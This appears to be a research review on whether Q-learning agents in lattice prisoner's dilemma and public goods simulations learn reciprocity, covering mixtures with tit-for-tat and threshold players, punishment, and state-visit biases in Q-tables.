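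The mean can also move without any change in behaviour, because it depends on the size of ΔQ as well as its sign. If 70% of agents have a ΔQ of −1 and the rest have +0.5, the mean is −0.55. If the negative values shrink to −0.4, the mean rises to −0.13, yet every agent makes the same choice as before. The share of agents with ΔQ above zero is closer to what agents do, but Ku and colleagues calculate it over the whole population, including agents that are not currently in the state. Agents in the state may have different preferences from the rest, since agents partly create their own surroundings.

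### States that agents rarely visit

Rarely visited states create a more serious problem, because they can produce a pattern that looks like graded reciprocity. All scores start at random, so in a state that an agent never visits, ΔQ is positive with a probability of one half, and its average over the population is zero. In the common states, where most neighbours defect, agents learn to prefer defection, so fewer than half have a positive ΔQ and the mean is negative. The share of agents with a positive ΔQ would therefore rise towards one half, and the mean towards zero, as states became rarer and more cooperative, even if agents had learned nothing about cooperative surroundings.

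The graded preference at k = 3 is unlikely to be left over from the random start, because agents probably entered that state often. If neighbours act independently and cooperate 29% of the time, all three neighbours of an agent cooperate in about 2.4% of rounds. In a run of 2 million rounds, the agent would enter this state about 49,000 times and try its less preferred action there about 240 times, which is enough to erase the starting scores. The score for that action may still be thousands of rounds out of date.

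Once the population had settled, an agent whose 12 neighbours each cooperate 7% of the time would almost never see all of them cooperate at once. It might at the beginning, when about half the agents cooperate. This opening phase lasted about 10,000 rounds in the reputation model of Zhao and colleagues. If it lasted as long here, an agent would see 12 cooperating neighbours two or three times. Its preference in that state would still depend mostly on chance, so the right-hand end of the curve for large neighbourhoods is poor evidence of reciprocity.

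More exploration would not solve this. Mangold and colleagues rely on random actions to ensure that agents visit all states often enough. This works with their two states because an agent can enter either one through its own actions. But an agent that counts its cooperating neighbours can enter a cooperative state only after those neighbours cooperate.

Researchers could separate learned preferences from those left over from random starting scores by counting only entries that agents have updated a minimum number of times. They could also start all scores at the same value, as Mangold and colleagues do, so that an untouched row shows no preference. A share clearly above one half in the most cooperative state would be a simpler sign of learning, because random starting scores alone would not produce it.

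### The absence of clusters

If network reciprocity sustained cooperation, cooperators should form compact groups. Sheng and colleagues saw no obvious clusters of cooperators in their population of plain learners, and Ku and colleagues found no obvious spatial patterns.

*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* gives the clearest comparison of imitators and Q-learners because it includes both on the same kind of lattice. Cooperators survived among imitators in clusters that kept changing shape, but among Q-learners they were scattered across the grid.

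Cooperation also changed differently over time in the two populations. Under network reciprocity, cooperation typically falls at first as defectors exploit isolated cooperators, then recovers once the surviving cooperators form clusters. Among the Q-learners, cooperation stayed near one half, then declined and levelled off without recovering.

This evidence rules out large, lasting clusters, but not smaller differences between the surroundings of cooperators and defectors. On the usual lattice, cooperating costs 0.1 and each cooperating neighbour adds 0.275, so cooperators earn more than defectors if they average at least 0.36 more cooperating neighbours. At f_C = 0.29, this would happen if about 35% of a cooperator's neighbours and 26% of a defector's neighbours cooperated, and a picture of such a lattice would look much like a random one.

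The public goods simulation shows a sign of such a difference. After the opening phase, cooperators earned more on average than defectors, although contributing always lowers an agent's own payoff within any one group. Cooperators can only have earned more if they had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and at the settings used they must have had at least half a neighbour more on average. The scattered cooperators were therefore not distributed independently of one another.

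Such a difference could also arise without network reciprocity. If agents respond to cooperation with cooperation, neighbours will tend to cooperate at the same time, so cooperators will have more cooperative neighbours even without permanent clusters. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could record how long particular groups of cooperators last and whether their members start cooperating in response to one another.

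*Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2024) studies Q-learners that observe their neighbours in a related game. As the return on contributions increases, the population moves from no cooperation to a moderate level, and then to a high one. The simulations also produce a chessboard pattern, in which more cooperative agents sit beside less cooperative ones rather than in clusters. This pattern emerges when cooperation is added up over many rounds, so a single snapshot may not show it.

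The finding that clusters don't form applies to particular designs of Q-learners, and some other reinforcement learners do form them. In their review, Zheng and colleagues describe a neural-network model in which clusters of cooperators grow as agents give more weight to the future, until everyone cooperates. They also cite work in which spatial reciprocity appears only if agents play and learn within overlapping neighbourhoods.

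### Cooperation in hostile surroundings

In the public goods study, most of the cooperation began among agents whose neighbours were mainly defectors, which seems to contradict simple reciprocity. Each agent starts a group with its four neighbours and learns only from its payoff in that group. If contributions are multiplied by F, contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 1 − F/5, and each contributing neighbour raises it by F/5. Apart from the scale of the payoffs, this is the lattice prisoner's dilemma.

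Cooperation appears above a threshold of F ≈ 3.29, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.15. In the six-state simulations of Zhao and colleagues, the population falls into full defection at a similar dilemma strength, about b = 0.18. Imitators in the public goods game needed a higher factor, about 4.59.

One of the agents' three states covers neighbourhoods where either three or all four neighbours defect. At F = 3.32, an agent with four defecting neighbours earns −0.34 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If one neighbour cooperates, the agent earns 0.33 by cooperating and 0.66 by defecting. The authors argue that agents learn to avoid complete defection. Agents that cooperate when most of their neighbours defect give up some payoff now but may make their neighbourhood more cooperative.

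Two features of the measurement weaken the conflict with reciprocity. First, agents spend most of their time among defectors, so most cooperation can occur there even if agents are more likely to cooperate elsewhere. If 10% of agents cooperate independently, defectors are in the majority in about 95% of neighbourhoods. Even if agents were three times as likely to cooperate in the other 5%, about 86% of all cooperation would take place among defectors. Second, neighbourhoods with no cooperators and those with one count as the same state, so they share a row in the table. Agents may be responding to the single cooperator, but the table cannot show whether they are.

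The proposed explanation also depends on neighbours that respond, because an agent's cooperation improves its surroundings only if it makes its neighbours more cooperative. Cooperation among defectors (a in the formula f_C = a/(1 − c)) and conditional cooperation (c) can therefore support each other. If everyone in a population of strict reciprocators defected, they would all keep defecting until some agents cooperated without having received cooperation.

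The same study tracked the Q-values of one agent surrounded mostly by defectors. Its ΔQ was usually negative but occasionally rose above zero, more often at F = 3.4 than at F = 3.32. An agent may therefore prefer cooperation at one moment and defection a little later, so the agents in which Sheng and colleagues and Ku and colleagues found positive values may not be a stable group of cooperators. Following the same agents over many rounds would show whether a population contains lasting reciprocators or most agents pass through a reciprocal phase.

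### How widely the evidence is shared

Nearly all published evidence on how these preferences depend on the neighbourhood, including both public goods studies, comes from Li Chen's group. Ku and colleagues note that the graded preferences they found agree with three earlier studies, but those studies don't independently confirm what plain learners do. Chen also co-wrote all three, and they found conditional cooperation mainly in populations with tit-for-tat players, threshold players or punishment.

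The learning settings are also nearly always the same. Ku and colleagues varied α and γ, but for those runs they reported the level of cooperation, not the preferences in each state. They kept b at 0.1 and ε at 0.01 throughout, so it is unknown whether the graded pattern holds in a harsher dilemma or with more exploration.

Independent work offers only a partial check. Mangold and colleagues, in Brazil, found little cooperation on a full lattice with α = 0.75, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. But their agents observe only their own last action, as do those in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, so neither study can show whether preferences change with the number of cooperating neighbours.

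Other researchers could run that test with existing code, since Ku and colleagues have published theirs and Zhao and colleagues have published code for the six-state learners in their mixed populations. They could run both state designs with the same payoffs and a range of exploration rates, and count the visits to each state. The results would show how much of the graded pattern comes from the state design and how much of it the agents learned.

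## Learners among tit-for-tat and threshold players

Learners surrounded only by other learners cannot count on a response when they cooperate. Two studies from Li Chen's group mixed Q-learners with agents that follow a fixed reciprocal rule. In both, the learners' mean ΔQ became negative among defectors and positive among cooperators, which meets the criterion for full reciprocity. However, only one of the two fixed rules gives a learner a clear reason to treat cooperative and hostile neighbourhoods differently.

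### Mixing in tit-for-tat

A lattice agent cannot answer four neighbours separately, so Sheng and colleagues adapted tit-for-tat. In each round, a tit-for-tat player picks one of its four neighbours at random and repeats that neighbour's last action towards all four. It ignores payoffs and does not explore. Sheng and colleagues combined this rule with ten-state Q-learning in three ways:

| Mixing | How agents get their rule |
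|---|---|
| Fixed | Each agent receives one rule at the start and keeps it; a share ω of agents play tit-for-tat |
| Random | Each agent draws a rule every round, tit-for-tat with probability ω |
| Adaptive | Each agent changes its rule whenever its payoff is lower than in the round before |

With random and adaptive mixing, every agent has a Q-table and updates it in every round, including those in which it plays tit-for-tat.

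All three kinds of mixing raised cooperation at b = 0.1. With fixed mixing, f_C was about 0.86 when half the players were learners and half played tit-for-tat, compared with 0.29 for learners alone and 0.51 for tit-for-tat players alone. Almost everyone cooperated when tit-for-tat players made up more than 80% of the population but not all of it. With random mixing, f_C came close to 1 at ω = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With adaptive mixing, f_C dipped slightly in the first 100 rounds and was close to 1 after about 10,000 rounds, with agents using the two rules about equally often.

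The value of 0.51 for tit-for-tat players alone is left over from the random start. Each agent has four neighbours that each copy it with probability 1/4, so every action produces one copy on average and the expected number of cooperators stays constant. A few learners that nearly always cooperate change this, because tit-for-tat players copy their cooperation but the learners don't copy defection. The tit-for-tat players should then drift towards the learners' level of cooperation, however few learners there are. Sheng and colleagues found that very few learners were enough for almost full cooperation, although it took longer to reach, and they describe the learners as catalysts.

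The same reasoning explains why, with fixed mixing, tit-for-tat players cooperated slightly more than learners, most visibly when learners were in the majority. Tit-for-tat players copy the learners next to them, and those learners have the most reason to cooperate. Learners surrounded by other learners cooperate less, but they have no tit-for-tat neighbors to copy them.

Sheng and colleagues saw no obvious clusters when the population was half learners and half tit-for-tat players, and concluded that network reciprocity did not cause the cooperation. Large clusters did form when everyone played tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat players ignore payoffs, so these clusters came from copying alone and gave cooperators no advantage.

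### The change of sign

The mean ΔQ of the learners depended on the number of cooperating neighbours as follows:

| Cooperating neighbours | Learners alone | Fixed mixing, ω = 0.5 | Random mixing, ω = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About −4 | Below −15 | Negative |
| 1 | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| 3 | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| 4 | Negative | Above 15 | Positive |

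With fixed mixing, the mean also rose with each additional cooperating neighbour. The signs were the same whether the agent had last cooperated or defected. A ten-state table can represent moody conditional cooperation, so these signs lack that pattern because of what the agents learned.

The sizes of ΔQ are harder to interpret. Even with summed payoffs, 15 is far more than an agent could lose by defecting once. In a half-and-half population, a defection leads on average to half a copied defection in the next round, a quarter in the round after, and so on, about one in total. Learners would add few defections, because on average they keep cooperating as long as at least one neighbour does. Even if all the copied defections came from the agent's own neighbours, it would lose about 1.1 from them and gain 0.4 immediately, so the true ΔQ among four cooperators should be no more than about 0.7.

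Outdated scores are a likely cause, especially for agents surrounded by defectors. If neighbours acted independently at f_C = 0.86, an agent would see four defectors in about 0.04% of rounds. Over 2 million rounds, this would happen about 770 times, and the agent would try its less preferred action in about four of them. Four updates leave two thirds of the old score in place. Meanwhile, the score for defecting rises as the population becomes more cooperative. Defectors probably cluster more than this calculation assumes, so agents may update these scores more often. Even so, a mean below −15 reflects learners' early experience more than the reward they would lose by cooperating later.

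Sheng and colleagues also report the share of agents with a positive ΔQ under adaptive mixing. Very few agents had one when all four neighbours defected, but more than 60% did when two or more cooperated. Nearly all did in the most common state, which held almost 90% of the population. They label this state as having defected against four cooperators, but this must be a mistake, because if 90% of agents defected, hardly any could have four cooperating neighbours. Having cooperated with four cooperators would fit the high cooperation level.

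### How many tit-for-tat neighbours a learner needs

Sheng and colleagues sorted the learners at ω = 0.25 by how many of their neighbours played tit-for-tat. The shares in this table follow from random placement:

| Tit-for-tat neighbours | Share of learners | Mean preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Defection in every state |
| 1 | 42% | Cooperation begins to appear |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 26% | Cooperation in every state |

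A short calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a similar threshold. Suppose a learner has m tit-for-tat neighbours and looks only one round ahead. Each of them copies it with probability 1/4, so cooperating instead of defecting raises the expected number of cooperating neighbours in the next round by m/4. In averaged payoffs, each additional cooperating neighbour is worth (1 + b)/4, and the learner discounts this by γ. Cooperating costs b now, so it pays if:

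γ × (m/4) × (1 + b)/4 > b

Solving for m gives:

m > 16b/[γ(1 + b)]

At b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 1.6, so two tit-for-tat neighbours are enough and one is not. Summing the payoffs multiplies both sides of the first inequality by four and leaves the threshold unchanged. The same formula gives the largest dilemma strength at which cooperation would pay:

| Tit-for-tat neighbours | Largest b at which cooperation pays |
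|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.29 |

As b increases, learners with few tit-for-tat neighbours should therefore stop cooperating first. This is consistent with the gradual decline in cooperation that Sheng and colleagues observed with fixed mixing.

The estimate leaves out everything after the next round, including copies of copies. It also ignores any response from learning neighbours and assumes the agent's scores are up to date. These omissions could explain why some cooperation appears with a single tit-for-tat neighbour. That neighbour provides 0.25 of the 0.40 additional cooperating neighbours needed. The other three could provide the remaining 0.15 if the agent's cooperation made each of them five percentage points more likely to cooperate.

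The omissions matter more with random mixing. Each of the agent's four neighbours then copies it with probability ω/4, so an average of ω neighbours copy it, and cooperation should earn more than defection only if ω exceeds about 0.40. Yet f_C came close to 1 at ω = 0.25. Either neighbours in learning mode also respond to the agent, or the agent's scores do not reflect what it would gain by defecting.

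### Why tit-for-tat neighbours do not teach reciprocity

A tit-for-tat neighbour copies the agent with probability 1/4 whatever the other players do, so it makes cooperation equally rewarding in every state. The estimate therefore predicts that learners with two or more such neighbours will always cooperate and that other learners will always defect. At ω = 0.25, the learners with two or more tit-for-tat neighbours did prefer cooperation in every state, even among four defectors. These learners therefore don't meet the criterion for learned reciprocity, although their tit-for-tat neighbours reciprocate.

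The change of sign at half and half needs another explanation. About 69% of learners there have two or more tit-for-tat neighbours. If all of these preferred cooperation when surrounded by four defectors, the other 31% would need a mean ΔQ below −48 to bring the overall mean below −15. With these payoffs, scores can only range from −4 to 44, so ΔQ cannot fall below −48. At least some learners with two or more tit-for-tat neighbours must therefore have preferred defection when surrounded by defectors, unlike those at ω = 0.25.

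Two causes are possible. Neighbouring learners may respond differently depending on how cooperative their own surroundings are, which would make the agent's incentive vary between states. Or agents may have learned early on to defect among defectors and then rarely returned to that situation. Sorting the learners at half and half by their number of tit-for-tat neighbours, and counting their visits to each state, would help distinguish these causes.

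### Oscillating cooperation

Cooperation reached high levels with random and adaptive mixing, but f_C fell and recovered repeatedly later in the runs. With random mixing at ω = 0.25, the mean preference for cooperation among four cooperators peaked around round 10,000 and then weakened, although it stayed positive.

Sheng and colleagues trace each decline in cooperation to agents in learning mode. Some defect while exploring, earn more and begin to defect regularly. Their surroundings become less cooperative, so other learners defect too, and clusters of defectors form. Agents in tit-for-tat mode copy the defections, which lowers the defectors' payoffs further. The learners eventually cooperate again, until the next exploratory defections restart the cycle.

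The one-round estimate fits this account. At ω = 0.25, a lone defector among cooperators gains 0.40 in summed payoffs, then loses about 0.25 in the next round after discounting. Defecting therefore appears worthwhile as long as few others do it. Once many do, each additional defecting neighbour lowers the agent's payoff by 1.1 per round. The mixed pair of learners in the two-player game went through a similar cycle.

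### Threshold players

Under the other fixed rule, a player's choice depends on its whole neighbourhood. Zhao and colleagues gave their hard conditional cooperators a threshold between 0 and 4. A player with threshold 0 always cooperates, while one with threshold 4 cooperates only when its neighbourhood is fully cooperative. The study mixed these players with six-state learners. The parameter ρ is the share of threshold players under fixed mixing and the probability that a player follows the threshold rule under random mixing.

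On their own, threshold players with thresholds of 0, 1 or 2 ended in full cooperation, and those with thresholds of 3 or 4 ended in full defection, largely because of the random start. When half the agents cooperate at random, a player has a 69% chance that at least two of its four neighbours cooperate, but only a 31% chance that at least three do. Cooperation therefore tends to grow from the first round when the threshold is 2 and to shrink when it is 3.

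Unlike a tit-for-tat player, a threshold player responds to a learner only when the learner's move is decisive. With threshold 3, this happens when exactly two of the player's other three neighbours cooperate. The following table gives the probability that the learner's move is decisive if each of those three neighbours cooperates independently with probability p:

| Threshold | p = 0.25 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.90 |
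|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

For a tit-for-tat neighbour, the corresponding figure is always 0.25. Threshold players, unlike tit-for-tat players, therefore create an incentive that depends on how cooperative the surroundings are. With threshold 3, a learner's cooperation is much more likely to lead a threshold neighbour to cooperate in moderately cooperative surroundings than in hostile ones. At ρ = 0.3, a learner has 1.2 threshold neighbours on average. These provide about 0.45 to 0.51 additional cooperating neighbours when p is between 0.50 and 0.75, slightly more than the 0.40 needed, but only 0.17 when p is 0.25.

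The results of fixed mixing follow this pattern:

| Threshold | Cooperation in the whole population as ρ grows | Cooperation among learners as ρ grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Rises | Falls below the level of learners alone |
| 2 | Rises | Rises, then falls above about ρ = 0.4 |
| 3 | Peaks near ρ = 0.3, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| 4 | Falls | Falls towards zero |

With threshold 3, learners raise cooperation enough for some threshold players to join in. When threshold players are in the majority, however, their neighbours are mostly other threshold players, and they defect together whatever the learners do. Above about b = 0.18, everyone defects, and players with threshold 3 make no difference. With threshold 4, a learner's move would matter most in very cooperative surroundings, but the population never becomes that cooperative.

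### A preference that shifts with the surroundings

At threshold 3 with fixed mixing, the learners' mean preferences were nearly the same in a cooperative population (ρ = 0.3) and an uncooperative one (ρ = 0.7):

| State (cooperators, including the agent) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | Defect | Defect |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 4 and 5 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The mean changes sign in both populations. In the first, an agent with these preferences keeps cooperating if at least two neighbours cooperated, and returns to cooperation after defecting if at least three did. In the second, these thresholds are three and four. As cooperation declines, learners require more cooperating neighbours before they cooperate, which reduces cooperation further. The bias of the six-state design may contribute to the positive signs.

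The change in a single preference explains only part of the difference in behaviour, because the agents were also in different states. States 3 and 4 were the most common at ρ = 0.3, whereas at ρ = 0.7 state 0 was the most common and each higher state was rarer than the one before. Two populations with almost the same conditional preferences can therefore have very different levels of cooperation.

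With random mixing, the decline was abrupt. At threshold 3, f_C fell from about 0.75 to 0.25 near ρ = 0.33 and then to zero near ρ = 0.41. Close to each drop, the same settings could produce either the higher or the lower value of f_C. The first drop coincided with the change in state 3, where the mean ΔQ was positive at ρ = 0.3 and negative at 0.4 and 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues compare the process to nucleation, in which a new phase of matter spreads from small seeds. At ρ = 0.3, learners occasionally met the threshold somewhere on the grid. The threshold players there then cooperated too, the learners earned more, and clusters of cooperators spread over the whole grid. At ρ = 0.4, small clusters formed but did not take over, and at 0.5 none formed. Clusters are thus compatible with conditional behaviour, as in the punishment model.

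In the low-cooperation outcome at ρ = 0.332, agents moved among states 2, 3 and 4 and between states 0 and 1, but not between states 1 and 2. Hostile neighbourhoods therefore had little chance of recovering. In the high-cooperation outcome, agents mostly remained in state 5, where their score for cooperating was about 8.3.

The number of jumps also depended on the dilemma strength, b. Both jumps occurred up to about b = 0.12, only one between 0.12 and 0.18, and none above 0.18. At threshold 4, cooperation disappeared in a single jump near ρ = 0.13.

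Letting agents choose their rule did not help at the higher thresholds. When agents switched after a fall in payoff, between 50% and 60% of them followed the threshold rule at any time. At threshold 3, this share is well above the range in which random mixing sustains cooperation, and f_C fell to zero. The same switching rule had led to almost full cooperation when tit-for-tat took the place of the threshold rule. In their review, Zheng and colleagues note that studies of mixed populations often find an optimal mixing ratio, but agents that react only to their last payoff will not necessarily reach it.

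Finally, Zhao and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of cooperating that rises smoothly with the number of cooperators. At threshold 3, this probability was about 0.12 with two cooperators, 0.50 with three and 0.88 with four, so one more cooperator raised it by at most 0.38 instead of from 0 to 1. With fixed mixing, the peak in cooperation disappeared. Zhao and colleagues explain that learners have less reason to meet the threshold if the threshold players may defect anyway.

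### Free-riding on tolerant neighbours

Learners exploit neighbours that do not retaliate. As the table of decisive moves shows, a player with threshold 0 never responds to its neighbours' moves, and one with threshold 1 stops cooperating only when all four neighbours defect. Learners cooperated less among these players than in a population of only learners, and less still as the number of threshold players grew. Overall cooperation rose only because the threshold players cooperated.

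A similar effect appeared with random mixing above ρ ≈ 0.85. For thresholds 0, 1 and 2, cooperation dipped slightly because agents in learning mode began to defect. At such high ρ, an agent's surroundings stay cooperative almost regardless of what it does. With adaptive mixing at these thresholds, agents in learning mode alternated between defecting in cooperative surroundings and cooperating again once the surroundings deteriorated.

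Zhao and colleagues connect this free-riding with hump-shaped cooperation, in which people contribute less once others contribute a great deal. The one-round calculation allows a hump at threshold 3, because a learner's move is less often decisive at p = 0.90 than at 0.75. But the published Q-tables for this threshold show no hump, since the mean ΔQ is positive in states 4 and 5. The evidence of free-riding comes from other thresholds, where Zhao and colleagues report how often learners cooperated but not their preferences in each state. It shows that learners defect in populations that tolerate defection, but this could happen without any single learner switching from cooperation to defection as its neighbours become more cooperative.

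Some fluctuations in these populations have causes other than free-riding. Near the first jump at threshold 3, f_C varied strongly on a 100 by 100 grid as clusters of defectors grew and shrank. The variation almost disappeared on a 300 by 300 grid, where many such clusters average out. The tit-for-tat oscillations appeared on 100 by 100 grids, so they may also consist of local cycles that would cancel out on a larger grid.

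A separate team found the same contrast between tolerant and retaliating partners with a different learning method. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, studied a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection 1. The learner used PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly:

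| The PPO learner's partner | Result |
|---|---|
| Another PPO learner | Joint payoff of 2, from mutual defection |
| An agent trained to cooperate throughout | The PPO learner earns 3.7, its partner 0.7 |
| An agent that defects for a while after being exploited, then cooperates again | Joint payoff of 5.99 out of a possible 6 |

The advantage of retaliation did not extend to a more complex game, in which two agents collect apples but must clean a river for the apples to grow. The joint reward averaged 14 for two PPO learners, 18 with the always-cooperative partner and 16 with the retaliating one, but varied widely between runs. Morri and colleagues suggest that coordination matters more than exploitation in this game.

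### Best responses and the meaning of reciprocity

One objection to these results is that the learners are not reciprocating, only choosing whatever earns the highest payoff against neighbours that do. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that a self-interested player's best strategy against tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every round. A learner that discovers this has learned something about its neighbours' rule without adopting it.

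*Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (Sobel, 2005) distinguishes intrinsic reciprocity, in which a person is willing to give something up to repay kindness or unkindness, from instrumental reciprocity, in which a selfish person returns kindness to keep a profitable relationship going. A Q-learner whose reward is its own payoff can only be reciprocal in the instrumental sense. That alone does not make "reciprocity" the wrong word for its behavior. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) found that most sacrifices people made in a repeated game experiment were consistent with selfish, forward-looking reciprocity.

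Even instrumental reciprocity requires a player to return unkindness as well as kindness. Learners at ω = 0.25 with two or more tit-for-tat neighbours don't meet this requirement, because they prefer cooperation even when all four neighbours have defected. Learners among threshold-3 players come closer. On average they prefer cooperation in cooperative surroundings and defection in hostile ones, and they have reason to, since their own cooperation is more likely to bring a response when their surroundings are cooperative. "Reciprocity" therefore describes their behaviour better, even though that behaviour is also a best response.

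*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), an early deep-learning study, tested whether such cooperation continues once the reciprocators are gone. It trained selfish agents, called innovators, alongside agents with a built-in tendency to reciprocate, called imitators. Besides the ordinary reward, an imitator received a penalty that grew with the difference between its "niceness" and the innovator's. Niceness measured how much an agent's actions helped or harmed others. The researchers defined it by hand in one version, and the imitator learned to estimate it in another.

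In Cleanup, a five-player game in which somebody has to clean a river before apples can grow, one innovator learned alongside four imitators. The innovator cleaned far more than selfish agents did on their own, and the group collected more apples. Imitators that only mimicked the innovator's general way of acting did not have this effect, because they did not adjust to its behaviour within an episode and so gave it nothing to learn from. When Eccles and colleagues let several copies of a trained innovator continue learning together without imitators, the copies' contributions and rewards quickly fell. The innovator's cooperation had depended on the imitators' responses, as the best-response objection implies.

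In Coins, a two-player game in which agents can pick up coins at each other's expense, Eccles and colleagues' imitators made innovators more cooperative, but did not achieve the near-perfect cooperation of an earlier algorithm that switched between distinct cooperative and defecting strategies. Eccles and colleagues attribute the difference to the clearer signal that switching gives a learner. The smoothed threshold rule on the lattice had a similar weakness.

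Training with varied partners may make behaviour conditional. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could see the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half of their games against another learner and half against a fixed-rule player with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. Without being told which kind of opponent they faced, they learned to identify the opponent's rule during the game and adapt to it, and pairs of learners came to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed-rule players, or told the agents whom they were facing, the learners ended in mutual defection.

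Adapting to fixed rules did not directly produce the cooperation between learners. An agent that adapts within a game is open to extortion, in which its opponent rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents tried to extort each other, both became more cooperative. A lattice learner under fixed mixing has less need to adapt within a game because it keeps the same four neighbours throughout the run. If enough of them play tit-for-tat, it can do well by cooperating in every state.

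## Punishment and reputation

Researchers can also make every agent a learner and change the rewards. Some models add a penalty for defecting next to cooperators, and others add a reputation that rises when an agent cooperates and falls when it defects. Ku and colleagues found that the mean ΔQ was negative in every state without such additions, which can make it positive in cooperative surroundings. But they also make the reward advantage of defecting vary with the surroundings, so ΔQ can change sign even if no neighbour responds to the agent's behaviour.

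### Punishing defectors

In the punishment model, Zhao and colleagues let each cooperator punish with probability ρ = 0.2 in each round. A cooperator that punishes targets all its defecting neighbours. Each of them loses a penalty p, and the punisher pays a cost c for each one. If Π is the payoff from the games, the rewards are:

| Agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cooperator that does not punish | Π |
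| Cooperator that punishes | Π − c × (number of defecting neighbours) |
| Defector | Π − p × (number of neighbours that punish it) |

Agents learn whether to cooperate but not whether to punish, because punishing is a fixed part of cooperating. An agent therefore cannot protect its own payoff by cooperating and leaving the punishment to others. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) instead gives each agent up to three Q-networks, each for a different ability. Direct punishment also raised cooperation in that study. Third-party punishment raised it further, but direct punishment produced the highest total reward.

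With n cooperating neighbours, cooperating instead of defecting changes an agent's expected reward in the lattice model by:

−b − ρc(4 − n) + ρpn

This formula assumes that agents average their four game payoffs. If they add them up, which the paper leaves open, the first term becomes −4b. At b = 0.1, p = 1 and c = 0.525, the gain from cooperating in a single round is:

| Cooperating neighbours | No punishment | Punishment, averaged payoffs | Punishment, summed payoffs |
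|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| 3 | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| 4 | −0.10 | +0.70 | +0.40 |

With punishment, an agent earns more in a single round by defecting among defectors and by cooperating among cooperators. If cooperative neighbourhoods tend to stay cooperative, even an agent that gave no weight to future rewards could learn to act this way. The penalty also arrives in the same round as the defection, so it always counts against defecting, whereas later retaliation can count against a different action.

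### Gradual and abrupt change

Zhao and colleagues found that cooperation rose gradually with the penalty when punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff only slightly (small c). When c was large, the fraction of cooperators stayed near zero until the penalty reached a critical range, then jumped to a high level. At c = 0.4, for example, cooperation died out with penalties of 0.60 to 0.62 but recovered and stayed high with penalties of 0.63 to 0.65.

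Raising the cost had a similar effect. Cooperation declined gradually with a penalty of 0.2 but collapsed abruptly with penalties of 0.6 or more. When punishment had a high cost and too small a penalty, f_C fell well below the 0.47 that plain learners reach without punishment. Zhao and colleagues explain that agents learn to avoid the cost of punishing by not cooperating.

The formula may explain why an abrupt change requires both a high cost and a high penalty. An agent among four defectors gains −b − 4ρc by cooperating, regardless of the penalty, so a high cost makes widespread defection harder to leave. Among four cooperators, the gain is −b + 4ρp, regardless of the cost, so a high penalty makes widespread cooperation harder to leave. When both are high, either outcome can sustain itself.

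The population's level of cooperation can depend on its history, an effect called hysteresis. At p = 1, Zhao and colleagues raised the cost from 0 to 1 and then lowered it. Over a range of costs, cooperation was high as the cost rose but almost absent as it fell. Reversing a small increase in cost may therefore not restore the cooperation that the increase destroyed.

### How the preferences change

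Zhao and colleagues followed the Q-tables at p = 1 and c = 0.525, where both outcomes are possible, in a run that ended in high cooperation. The states count cooperators, including the agent itself:

| Stage | Mean ΔQ | Most common state |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 rounds or so | Near zero in all states | None stands out |
| Decline | Negative in all states | 0 |
| Recovery | Positive in states 2 to 5, negative in 0 and 1 | 5 |

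In the random opening phase, an agent has two cooperating neighbours on average. If payoffs are summed, defection earns 0.21 more than cooperation, which would explain why the preferences first turn negative. If payoffs are averaged, cooperation earns slightly more, and the decline must come from the way agents learn.

As cooperation declines, the remaining cooperators earn most where they are next to one another. They receive more from their games and have fewer defectors to punish, while several neighbors may punish a defector among them. Agents in these clusters can therefore learn that cooperation is worthwhile in the higher states, even while most of the population defects.

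Zhao and colleagues conclude that players learn to reciprocate. The final mean preferences meet the criterion for full reciprocity, but the single-round reward also changes sign, so the changed incentive can largely explain the conditional cooperation. Repeating the simulation with γ = 0 would show how much of this cooperation depends on future rewards, because any remaining change of sign in the preferences would have to come from immediate rewards.

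### How patches of cooperators grow

The final preferences let a patch of cooperators expand. Consider a straight border between cooperators and defectors, and suppose that every agent follows the mean preferences:

| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | State | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator on the border | 3 | 4 | C |
| Defector facing it | 1 | 1 | D |
| The same defector after it has explored and cooperated | 1 | 2 | C |
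| Defector beside the one that explored | 2 | 2 | C |

A straight border stays where it is until a defector next to it happens to cooperate. That agent then continues to cooperate, and the defectors on either side of it start cooperating because each now has two cooperating neighbours. Their neighbours along the border follow in the next round, and so on until the whole row cooperates and the border is straight again.

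Exploratory defection does not spread in the same way. A border cooperator that defects once still has three cooperating neighbours, so it is in state 3 and returns to cooperation. The cooperators beside it also have enough cooperating neighbours to keep cooperating. Random moves therefore push the border outwards more easily than inwards. In the simulations, a random start produced patches with jagged borders, and these patches grew faster because more defectors touched two cooperators.

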